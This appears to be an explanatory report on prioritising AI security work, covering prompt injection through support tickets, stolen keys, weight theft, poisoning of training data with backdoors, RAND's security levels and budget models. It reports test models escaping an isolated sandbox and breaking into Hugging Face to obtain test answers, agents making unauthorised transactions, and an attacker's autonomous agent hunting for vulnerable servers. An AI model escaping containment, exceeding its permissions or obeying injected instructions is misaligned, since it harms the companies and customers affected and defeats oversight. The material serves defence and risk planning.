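Requiring an employee's approval lowers the chance that a successful injection leads to a harmful action. Approval should be required only for actions the company can't reverse, such as sending a file or paying money, because people who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests. The employee also needs to see the actual recipient and attachment, because a summary written by the model could be misleading if the model is already following an attacker's instructions.

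OpenAI has measured the effect of a weaker form of approval, a policy in the model's instructions that says when to ask the user first. In difficult workplace tasks, the policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell from 6.8% to 4.3%, but its rate of data leaks was almost unchanged, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI made these tasks confusing with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, so the results are better evidence about a model's mistakes than about attackers. Both models still made some unauthorised transactions under the policy, which relies on the model to ask. Software that holds every payment until an employee confirms it avoids this weakness.

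### Stolen keys, rate limits and detection

A thief who steals a key for a commercial model can use the model, or sell access to it, at the company's expense. The cost depends mainly on how fast the thief can spend and how long the key keeps working:

- Loss = spending per hour × hours until someone cancels the key or it expires

If a theft costs $400 an hour (an invented figure) and nobody notices it over a 60-hour weekend, the company loses $24,000. A spending limit of $20 an hour reduces that to $1,200. The limit doesn't make theft less likely, and it can interrupt the company's own service on a busy day, so the company needs to set it somewhat above normal use.

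Rotating keys, which means replacing them regularly, limits the damage from thefts that nobody notices. If the company replaces a key every 30 days and a theft is equally likely on any day, the thief has the key for 15 days on average, and the $20 hourly limit keeps the average loss to at most $7,200. Weekly replacement reduces these figures to 3.5 days and $1,680. Rotation achieves little while the thief can still get into the gateway and read the new key, so after a break-in like the one through LiteLLM, the company has to close the way in before it replaces the keys. Keys should also never be in the text given to a model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) recommends treating that text as something an attacker may be able to recover.

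Rate limits on tickets reduce the number of attempts, and detection can reduce it further. David C observes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed requests to use a tool can reveal an attacker before an attack succeeds. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success and the company blocks an account after 20 failures. An attacker who would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 attempts then has about an 18% chance. With five accounts, the chance rises to 63%, so staff should look for similar tickets from different customers as well as repeated ones from the same customer.

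To act on alerts, the company needs someone who can switch off the email tool at night, a way for the assistant to keep answering simple questions without it, and logs that show which files the model read and which messages it sent. Those logs will contain customers' data, so they need protection too.

### When the threat is no longer moderate

Malicious tickets are a moderate threat only while the assistant has modest powers. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes a test OpenAI ran on an AI-run vending machine in its office. GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trains to find such weaknesses, got the machine's agent to cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. The losses were small because the agent controlled only a vending machine. An agent with the same powers over a company's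 whole shop could lose far more before anyone noticed.

Attacks that exploit an assistant's payment rights can stay moderate in severity if ordinary software enforces a limit. If the assistant can refund at most $50 per order and $500 per day, a successful attacker can take no more than $500 before the next day. Administrator rights are harder to cap because an administrator can often remove the caps. If those rights let one malicious ticket cause the $2 million loss assumed earlier for the gateway bug, even a success rate of one in 20,000 would leave an expected loss of nearly $100,000 a year from 1,000 attempts. In Anthropic's Gray Swan test, the success rate of a single attempt against Opus 5 was 0.2%, or one in 500. The attacks in that test were chosen for their success against several models, so ordinary malicious tickets would probably succeed less often, but their success rate would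 have to be 40 times lower to reach one in 20,000.

Several small permissions can together have the same effect. Stephens describes a chain in which an injected instruction reaches a tool with too many permissions, and a poorly isolated plugin then gives access to other internal systems. The company should therefore review the threat whenever the assistant gains a tool, a login or a connection to another agent. It should base the new rating on the worst a stranger could do with everything the assistant can then reach.

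The number of agents that read the same text also matters. Anthropic points out that one malicious instruction on a public web page or in a shared document can affect every agent that processes it. If the company uses a hundred agents that all read the same supplier's catalogue, a $600 loss could become a $60,000 loss in one afternoon, even if no agent has gained new powers.

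## Protecting against severe attacks that are seldom seen

The mail-order company can find out how often people attack its support assistant by reading its own tickets and logs. These records are much less help with an attack that may never have happened to the company or to anyone like it. Suppose the company stops renting a model and runs its own, trained further on old tickets, on a closed network that only a few engineers can use. Someone could now copy the weights, plant bad examples in the training data, or break through the barrier around the network. Each of these attacks would be serious, and the company has no record of any of them.

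### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the trained model without paying for the training, and can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes.

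The owner can't get a stolen copy of a model back. NTIA, a US government agency, notes that legal take-down requests can limit the spread of large models better than small ones, because large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Such requests wouldn't help against a foreign intelligence service with its own data centre.

There is little public evidence of model theft. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. These leaks don't show how often outsiders try to break in.

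Copying a model by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, is much more common. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based firms of similar campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

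Distillation produces an imitation of a model, and securing the weights doesn't prevent it because the copier uses the public service. Limiting each account's use wouldn't help much either, because Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily match. A developer therefore has to look for accounts that behave alike. Distillation is a likely attack and belongs with the stolen keys and malicious tickets.

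### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

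The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a run of random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller models and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

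Planting 250 documents in the training data produced a working backdoor at every model size, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of that data, they would need to plant about 600 times as much text.

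The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. This experiment is the closest to the mail-order company's situation, so a large archive of honest tickets would probably not weaken the effect of planted ones.

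The number 250 shouldn't be taken as a general threshold. Leading commercial models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and producing gibberish is a crude behaviour that does limited harm. The researchers also put the documents into the training set themselves, while a real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters. In another test, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor.

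Restoring an earlier version of the model removes the poisoning but doesn't reverse the refunds it has already approved. Detecting the poisoning is harder, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. The study cites earlier work which found that tampering with public web text is practical, but this doesn't show how often anyone tries it. Attempts on commercial models may be rare, or some may have gone undiscovered.

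### Flaws in isolated systems

A critical flaw in an isolated training or inference system can expose whatever the isolation was protecting, including code, data and weights. The company can rebuild the machines but can't take back what an intruder copied. Such flaws tend to get low priority because outsiders can't reach them, and CISA's directive lets many of them wait until the next upgrade.

ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* describes a July 2026 test of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both with their refusals reduced. The test ran in what OpenAI called a highly isolated environment, whose one opening was an internal server that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research environment until they reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company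 that hosts AI models and datasets, to get answers to the test.

In *Autonomous Threat*, Conger reports that Hugging Face's chief executive called the breach possibly the first incident of its kind, so a forecast based on past frequency would have put its likelihood close to zero. Better evidence was available, since OpenAI was running the test to find out how well these models could chain flaws into an attack. Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor quoted by Conger, thought OpenAI had not built an adequate sandbox. The breach is a single case, and the attackers were the developer's own test agents, so it is weak evidence about how often outsiders will get into isolated systems.

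### What a quiet record can show

Suppose a company has *n* independent system-years without a theft, for example *n* separate systems that each ran for a year. If the chance of a theft in any one year is *p*, the chance of such a quiet record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this 5%:

- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The rule of three applies here too, with years in place of tickets. After 20 years without a theft, the yearly chance of one could still be as high as about 15%. If a theft would cost $50 million, the record alone can't rule out an expected loss of $7.5 million a year. To lower the bound to 0.5%, the figure in the earlier invented example, the company would need 600 years without a theft.

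Even this bound assumes that the years are independent and that the company would notice any theft. If twenty servers share a login, an attacker who breaches one will probably breach them all, so running them for a year provides little more evidence than one system-year. If the company would notice only half of all thefts, 20 years without a detected theft provide only as much evidence as ten, and the bound doubles to 30%. RAND says that most intrusions by the most persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

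Experts' estimates can fill part of the gap. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights and asked specialists to rate from 1 to 5 how likely each class of attacker was to succeed in a single operation against an average technology company. It then showed them the provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops. Most of the specialists commented on only a minority of the methods. They agreed fairly well about weak attackers but much less about strong ones. The scores don't account for how often attackers try, so a company can't convert a 4 into a yearly probability.

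A company can decide which classes of attackers it intends to withstand, then work out what protection that takes, without estimating how likely an attack is.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND matches five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to five classes of attacker. Each level includes everything in the levels below it:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
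|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate, opportunistic effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them | Two |
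| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into the hardware | Four |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | Eight |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. In 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* made a first attempt to set out the requirements for data centres. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3's measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

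The levels are more useful as checklists than as scores, because an attacker needs only one gap. Strong encryption doesn't make up for an employee who takes bribes, and an attacker can avoid all the protection around one copy of the weights by stealing a forgotten second copy. RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applies the same levels to research ideas, which are harder to guard because someone can pass them on in a brief conversation.

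The mail-order company's model would interest a disgruntled employee or a criminal who wants traces of customers' data, but hardly an intelligence service. SL2 is a reasonable target, but RAND left insiders out of that level and calls them one of the biggest risks to a system protected only to that level. The company should therefore also adopt SL3's controls on who can copy the weights.

### What developers commit to

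Anthropic's 2025 policy required its ASL-3 security standard to leave a model "highly protected" against non-state attackers. The standard covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, and excluded state programmes that target the company specifically. In May 2025 the company widened the insider exclusion from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state to all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised (Anthropic, 2026).

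Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at SL4 for models that could significantly help skilled teams create new biological or chemical weapons, or that could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic says it can't commit to following this recommendation alone. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company earlier promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. It now argues that a lone developer who pauses would fall behind, leaving those with the weakest protections to set the pace.

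That argument works better for pausing than for security. Strong security protects Anthropic's own weights whatever its rivals do, although the public benefits less if a thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere. SL4 also slows research, so a company that adopted it alone would still be at a competitive disadvantage.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists controls on unreleased weights, including encryption, approval by more than one person, rate-limited access and restrictions on outgoing connections. It covers insiders through screening, training and monitoring. It doesn't name the outside attackers that these controls are meant to stop, so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI designed them for criminals or for states. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint about an older OpenAI policy. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging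 Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting that policy.

Vagueness is common in these documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises.

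### Measures for rare attacks

How well isolation works depends on the few connections that remain. A team should list everything that crosses the boundary, then treat the machines that handle those connections as exposed, since an attacker may already be inside trying to get out. OpenAI's package server needed that treatment. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxing, network access and permissions, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports, and accepted slower research as a result. The mail-order company could remove its package server and have an engineer bring in checked packages once a month.

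Two-person access means nobody can copy the weights without a colleague's approval. Suppose 20 employees have access, and an attacker has an independent 0.5% chance each year of gaining control of each employee or their account. The chance of a theft is about 9.5% a year if the attacker needs only one person, and about 0.45% if they need two. Also reducing the number of employees with access from 20 to five lowers it to about 0.025%. In practice, one phishing campaign could catch both people, and an intruder who controls the approval software needs neither of them. Anthropic planned to combine approval by several people with temporary permissions and a hardware device that employees must use for each request.

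Limits on outbound data slow the theft of a model's weights while still letting its replies through, because the weights are much larger than the text. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which is still enough for hundreds of short replies every second. The delay helps only if someone is watching for theft. It is also much shorter for small models. An 8-billion-parameter model, like one the mail-order company might run, takes up about 16 gigabytes, and a thief could copy it through the same limit in under four hours. The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly over such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

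Provenance checks establish where data, software and weights came from and whether anyone has changed them since. A digital signature on a weights file lets the company detect a substituted file, but not a backdoor added before signing. For training data, the company should record who filed each ticket and limit how many it takes from any one customer. It can also read a random sample. If 250 of 50,000 tickets are malicious, a sample of 500 has about a 92% chance of including at least one. The reader may not recognise it, though, because a ticket that teaches the model to approve refunds may look ordinary. That sample is 1% of the tickets, and nobody could read even that share of the text used to train a large commercial model.

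Teams need to practise recovery because they will do it rarely and in a hurry. The company should keep old versions of the model and its training data where an intruder on the main network can't alter them. These versions have to go back far enough to predate a backdoor, which may be months old before anyone finds it. Once a year, engineers could restore an old version, replace every key and measure how long the work takes. Nobody can make stolen weights secret again, so a theft exercise should cover how quickly staff can cut the connection, find out what was taken and warn the customers whose data may be in the model.

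The company will still postpone some repairs. If it postpones one on an isolated server, it should write down the reason and what would change its mind:

- *Flaw*: an administrator's tool on the weights server gives total control to anyone who can reach it.
- *Reason for waiting*: only two machines can reach the server, and the repair means stopping the assistant for a day.
- *Reopen if*: another machine gets access, someone finds a flaw in either of the two, attack code appears, or the company starts running agents on that network.
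- *Decide again by*: 1 March, whatever has happened.

The date is there in case nobody notices when one of the conditions is met. The condition about agents comes from the July breach, which started from the inside.

### A fixed minimum for irreversible losses

Some organisations may want to keep a minimum level of protection against losses they can't undo, even when the estimated probability is tiny. The usual argument is that such estimates are often badly wrong. In the earlier weight-theft example, plausible errors put the yearly chance anywhere from 0.06% to 4%. Overestimating the chance wastes some money each year until the company corrects the mistake, but a company that underestimates it may not find out until the weights are gone. Some protection also takes years to build, so companies can't wait for a clear warning before starting.

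Expected loss can already handle part of this. If 0.06%, 0.5% and 4% seem equally likely to be the true figure, the company should use their average, about 1.5%, which raises the expected loss from $250,000 to about $760,000 a year. It can then compare that with the cost of protection. But averaging accounts only for doubts the company knows it has. Averaging wouldn't have helped a team that was sure its sandbox had no way out, though a fixed minimum might have.

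One argument against a minimum is that it takes engineers away from harm that is already happening. An engineer who spends two months isolating the weights server can't spend that time restricting which files the assistant can open, a change that saved $9,000 a year in the earlier example of malicious tickets. There is also no obvious place to stop, because people can always imagine a worse disaster or a more capable attacker. Implementing half of SL4 may not stop a state hacking group at all, in which case the company has paid for protection it doesn't have. Common attacks can also do irreversible harm, because if the assistant emails a customer's file to a stranger, the company can't recall it any more than it could recall stolen weights.

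A minimum makes most sense for a developer whose stolen model could help someone build a weapon. Strangers would bear most of that loss, so it doesn't appear in the developer's own expected-loss calculation. The mail-order company has a weaker case and should keep its minimum small. It could define the minimum as a list of measures instead of a share of the budget: one copy of the weights, two people required to release it, an offline backup and a yearly recovery exercise. These would take perhaps two weeks of work a year, and the backup and exercise would also help after an ordinary break-in.

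## Dividing a fixed budget of security work

Security measures compete for the same engineers' time. To choose between them, a team can estimate how much expected loss each one would remove:

- Benefit = *p* × *L* × fraction removed

It then picks the set of measures that removes the most loss within the hours it has. The last factor matters because few measures remove a loss entirely, and because the largest risk isn't always the one that a day's work would reduce most.

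### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a valuable model and has 100 hours of security work to divide among five problems. Token abuse here means outsiders run up bills with stolen access tokens. All the figures are invented, including the severity scores for problems that would have no CVE.

| Problem | Severity | Yearly probability | Loss | Hours | Fraction removed | Benefit | Benefit per hour |
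|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway bypass | 8.8 | 0.40 | $500,000 | 10 | 0.95 | $190,000 | $19,000 |
| Isolated cluster flaw | 9.8 | 0.005 | $2 million | 60 | 0.95 | $9,500 | $158 |
| Prompt injection | 6.5 | 0.60 | $150,000 | 20 | 0.70 | $63,000 | $3,150 |
| Weight theft | 9.1 | 0.01 | $50 million | 70 | 0.50 | $250,000 | $3,571 |
| Token abuse | 4.3 | 0.95 | $20,000 | 50 | 0.60 | $11,400 | $228 |

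The team could work down the list in three different orders, skipping whatever no longer fits:

| Order | Measures completed | Hours used | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Cluster flaw, gateway, prompt injection | 90 | $262,500 |
| Likelihood | Token abuse, prompt injection, gateway | 80 | $264,400 |
| Benefit per hour | Gateway, weight theft, prompt injection | 100 | $503,000 |

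A team that works in order of severity spends its first 60 hours on the cluster flaw, which leaves too little time for weight theft. A team that works in order of likelihood makes the same mistake with token abuse. Following severity without skipping anything would be far worse, because the team would put its last 40 hours into weight theft, finish only the cluster repair and remove $9,500.

Half of the $503,000 depends on a 1% chance of weight theft, which nobody can measure. The gateway and prompt injection take 30 hours, and the other 70 can go either to weight theft or to token abuse, which removes $11,400. Weight theft is the better choice as long as its probability is above about 0.046% a year, so the 1% could be more than twenty times too high without changing the decision.

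Ranking by the hour would switch to token abuse slightly too early, at about 0.064%, because it doesn't account for the 20 hours that token abuse would leave idle. At 0.05%, the set chosen this way would remove $264,400, compared with $265,500 for the best set. Finding the best set exactly is a knapsack problem, and *Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) treats the choice of security controls as one. Five measures have only 32 combinations, so a spreadsheet can check them all.

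An error in the estimated hours could do more damage. If the work on weight theft takes 80 hours instead of 70, it no longer fits in the budget with the other two measures, and the company would have to give up the $63,000 from the work on prompt injection.

### Measures that overlap

The table assumes that each measure affects one problem, but one measure often helps with several. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, therefore rank actions instead of flaws, dividing the risk each action removes by the effort it takes. They measure risk as the expected number of exploits per day. A patch that closes three flaws on a machine is one action, and so is a firewall change that protects every machine behind it.

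In Shaffer and Voicu's illustration, which uses made-up data for about 3,000 machines, upgrading the encryption library OpenSSL fixes 2,249 instances of flaws and a macOS update fixes 3,901. The OpenSSL upgrade removes over two and a half times as much risk, because attackers can reach the machines that need it from the internet. The order of the actions is more believable than the amounts of risk removed, since the top action, a Chrome update, supposedly prevents 14 exploits a day. The method applies EPSS's worldwide probabilities to individual machines, and Shaffer and Voicu concede that they haven't worked out how global exploitation translates into local incidents.

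When measures overlap, their benefits also don't simply add up. Suppose the work on token abuse introduces short-lived tokens with spending limits, which would also cut the loss from a gateway bypass by 30%. Before the gateway is repaired, this work removes $11,400 + 0.3 × $200,000 = $71,400 of risk. After the repair, only $10,000 of gateway risk is left, so it removes $14,400. The team should recalculate the remaining benefits each time it chooses a measure. Two controls that each stop 70% of the same attacks stop 91% together if they work independently, and less if the same trick defeats both.

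*RiskBridge* (2026) treats the choice of patches as a set-cover problem, looking for a low-cost set of patches that together cover all the risks, to avoid duplicating protection. For each possible patch, *VulRG* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) recalculates the risk of the whole system, including components that depend on the vulnerable one, and chooses the patch that lowers it most.

### Uncertain inputs

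Rankings can stay mostly the same even when their inputs are quite uncertain. Shaffer and Voicu drew 1,000 sets of plausible values for the effectiveness of five controls and ranked the actions again with each set. The top five actions never changed, provided the team had some evidence about each control, and only actions with nearly equal benefits in the middle of the list changed places. But they varied only how well the controls work, and the probability of a rare attack is usually much less certain.

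For each uncertain input, a team can find the value that would change its decision, then refine the estimate only if the true value could plausibly lie past that point. The cluster flaw would rank above token abuse per hour of work if the flaw's probability were 0.72% a year instead of 0.5%. Nobody can estimate the probability precisely enough to distinguish those two figures, so the order of the last two measures is close to arbitrary.

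The fraction removed is easy to overestimate because it often comes from a control's own logs. A filter that catches 70% of attacks but logs only those it catches appears from its logs to stop almost everything. For prompt injection, using 100% instead of 70% would raise the estimated benefit from $63,000 to $90,000. Staged attacks give a better estimate because the testers know how many they sent, though they can only try techniques they have thought of.

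### Losses the company might not survive

Expected loss understates the severity of losses that could ruin a company. A company worth $60 million would easily survive losing $500,000, but a $50 million theft would leave it with a sixth of its value. One common correction measures a loss by its effect on the logarithm of the company's remaining value, so that each further million lost hurts more than the last. On that scale, the $50 million loss is about 214 times as bad as the $500,000 loss, though it is only 100 times as large in dollars. Weight theft then keeps its place in the budget as long as its probability is at least about 0.021% a year.

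The logarithm is only a convention. Directors may find it easier to set a limit, such as no more than a 0.5% chance a year of losing over $20 million. The work on weight theft would halve the 1% chance and just meet that limit, so the company would have to do it whatever its benefit per hour. The loss estimate is also likely to be too low. Shaffer and Voicu suggest using a log-normal curve, a standard choice for lopsided losses, in a later version of their model, but note that it understates the most extreme losses.

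### Attackers who switch targets

Blocking one attack can make another more likely. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, recovered a log of this happening. An attacker in China was running the DeepSeek model through Hermes Agent, an open-source program that let the model use a command line and act on its own. On 7 May 2026, the agent tried to exploit CVE-2026-33017, the Langflow flaw that others had attacked within 20 hours of its disclosure. It found 84 Langflow servers and identified one with a vulnerable version, but the attack needed either automatic login or a public workflow, and that server had neither.

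The agent dropped Langflow because it had so few installations. It counted installations of ten product families, searched GitHub for popular attack code, and chose n8n, another workflow tool, with about 647,000 installations. One of the two n8n flaws it tried was CVE-2025-68613, which had dropped off Martinuz and Ceravolo's severity list when its score fell to 8.8. The agent sampled roughly 100 of the 25,209 n8n servers in China and found three running vulnerable versions. It failed again, because this attack needed a file-upload form that was usable without logging in.

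The switch moved the danger away from companies that ran only Langflow and onto others. A company that ran both tools would have gained less from securing Langflow than *p* × *L* suggests. Protecting both tools took little work, and UT Austin's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) calls it "ordinary configuration hygiene". Unit 42, whose parent company sells protection against such attacks, stresses how narrowly the agent failed. The attacker had more success working manually, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers of the programming tool Marimo. We can't tell from one log how often attackers switch targets, but an agent makes it easy for them to do so.

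In the worked example, suppose that closing the gateway sends some attackers to the assistant and raises the probability of prompt injection from 0.60 to 0.70. That adds $15,000 of expected loss, or $4,500 if the team has already removed 70% of the prompt injection risk. Even if the team hasn't reduced that risk, the gateway repair is still worth $175,000 and comes first.

Switching matters more when two routes lead to the same target. If one route to a customer database gives attackers a 30% chance of success and another gives them 25%, blocking the better one lowers their chance by only five points, because they can switch to the other. *Optimizing Investments in Cyber Hygiene for Protecting Healthcare Users* (2020) notes that a plain knapsack calculation leaves out the attacker's behaviour. *Optimal security hardening over a probabilistic attack graph* (2022) includes it by finding the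 attacker's best remaining route for each set of controls that fits the budget, then choosing the set that makes this route least likely to succeed.

### How much to spend

The company could raise its budget above 100 hours. If an hour costs $100, the two measures it left out would cost $11,000 and remove $20,900 of expected loss, so it should pay for another 110 hours. The cluster repair is worthwhile unless an hour costs more than $158.

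Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb proposed a more general answer in 2002. In their model, a company faces a breach with probability *v* and loss *L*. If it spends *z*, the probability falls to *S*(*z*, *v*). The best amount is the one that maximises:

- Net benefit = (*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)) × *L* − *z*

At that amount, the last dollar spent saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of *S*, the best amount is never more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the expected loss *v* × *L*. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains the assumptions behind this:

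- Each additional dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before.
- Enough spending can bring the probability as close to zero as the company likes, though never to zero.
- Spending doesn't change the size of the loss.

Weight theft in the worked example has an expected loss of $500,000. Suppose that spending $125,000 would halve its probability and spending $250,000 would cut it to a third of its original level. The first $125,000 reduces the expected loss by $250,000, but the next $125,000 reduces it by only about $83,000. If the probability follows the same curve in between, the best amount to spend is $125,000, or 25% of the expected loss. The 37% limit, about $184,000, is a ceiling, and a company that treated it as a target would overspend here.

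The best amount to spend on protecting data doesn't always rise with its vulnerability. In a hypothetical example in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, a data set worth $100 million justifies spending $4 million if the chance of a breach is 60%, but only $3 million if it is 80%. The example assumes that the first few million reduce the risk more when the data is more exposed, which leaves less to gain from the fourth million.

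Mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to many other forms of *S*, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, constructs cases that meet all of the original conditions and justify spending nearly 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxes one technical condition about smoothness, the justified share can get arbitrarily close to 100%. For example, if $90,000 removes a $100,000 expected loss completely and smaller sums remove it only in proportion, the company should spend $90,000. Willemson also describes exceptions found by Kjell Hausken, in which spending does little until it reaches a certain level. Defences against state hackers may work this way.

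The Gordon-Loeb model also leaves out harm to outsiders unless the company adds it to *L*, which raises the ceiling. This matters for a developer whose AI model could hurt outsiders if stolen. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of a single decision and lets attacks arrive in clusters. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who also weighs costs against gains.

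In September 2026 Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou restated the 37% benchmark for attacks that use AI. University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) says companies can keep the static model current by updating its inputs. Updating them helps only if the shape of *S* is right, and Willemson sees no reason to assume that the original formulas describe any real situation. The benchmark is useful for questioning a very large budget but much less useful for deciding how to divide a budget.

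### Setting up the work

A team needs a separate track for work that can't wait for the next planning meeting. It would cover exposed flaws that attackers are already using or that would let strangers take full control with an automated attack. CISA's four questions are a reasonable test of what qualifies, and Inside Privacy reports that the agency's acting director encourages organisations outside government to adopt similar rules. If a weakness has no CVE, an attack recorded in the company's own logs should be enough to qualify it.

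The urgent lane needs more hours than it uses on average. Stucke (2026), in *Rethinking Vulnerability Remediation as a Capacity Allocation Problem*, modelled this with 2,000 issues from projects of the Apache open-source foundation. His figures imply that critical issues needed about 17.7% of the projects' capacity:

| Capacity reserved for critical issues | Share of the reserve in use | Estimated average time to resolve one |
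|---|---|---|
| 19.7% | 90% | 640 days |
| 25.4% | 70% | 137.5 days |
| 35.5% | 50% | 46.7 days |

The actual average was 265 days, so in the model a reserve barely above the average need does worse than the projects did without one. Work arrives unevenly, and a reserve with little spare capacity can't clear the backlog after a busy month.

The model's times are too optimistic because it treats the reserved staff as one very fast worker. That is how it gets 46.7 days for issues that it assumes take 123.3 days on average even without a queue. Nobody has tried the reservation in practice. In a separate replay of the Apache data, putting the most severe issues first cut the delay for critical ones by 227 days without extra capacity, so a team that can interrupt its other work may need a smaller reserve.

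If urgent work has averaged 18 of every 100 hours, the company might set aside 25 for it, allocate 65 by benefit per hour, and reserve 10 for rare, severe attacks. In the worked example, fixing the exposed gateway takes 10 of the urgent hours, and work on weight theft takes 70 of the 75 planned and reserved hours. If nothing else urgent comes up, the remaining 20 hours are enough for the work on prompt injection, and the total is again $503,000. Otherwise, the work on prompt injection is postponed.

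After that, the 10 hours reserved in each round can go to the cluster flaw, which would take six rounds to repair. Those 60 hours would remove about $4,200 more in expected loss if they reduced it at the same hourly rate as work on token abuse. That is a modest price for protection against a badly wrong probability, and the reserve also builds the fixed minimum for irreversible losses into the budget.

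It also matters whose hours are available. Suppose only one engineer can do the work on weight theft and has 60 hours free. The company's best result is then $264,400, which is $238,600 worse than if that engineer had ten more hours. Training a second person may be worth more than any measure on the list except the weight-theft work it makes possible. Stucke found large differences in how much colleagues could help. With a quarter of capacity reserved for critical work, the responsible teams at the software project Qt could handle 12.8% of that work alone and 98.1% if teams with shared experience helped each other. At the database project MariaDB, the figure was 14.2% with or without help, because the helpers were overloaded too.

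### Deferrals and re-ranking

Every measure that doesn't fit becomes a deferral, which the team records as in the earlier example of the weights server. The record should also include the estimates and the value that would change the decision. For the cluster flaw, that might be a probability of 0.72% a year, or any new connection to the cluster. Certain events should make the team recalculate without waiting for the date:

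| Event | What to recalculate |
|---|---|
| CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue, or a credible report describes attacks | Probability, and whether the flaw belongs in the urgent lane |
| Somebody publishes working attack code | Probability |
| Strangers gain a way to reach a machine, or to write text that an agent reads | Probability |
| An agent gains a tool, a login or access to more data | Loss |
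| The company changes its model or prompts | Probability, and the fraction that existing defences remove |
| The team completes a measure | Benefits that overlap with it, and the attackers' next-best route |
| Work runs well over its estimate | Hours, and what still fits |

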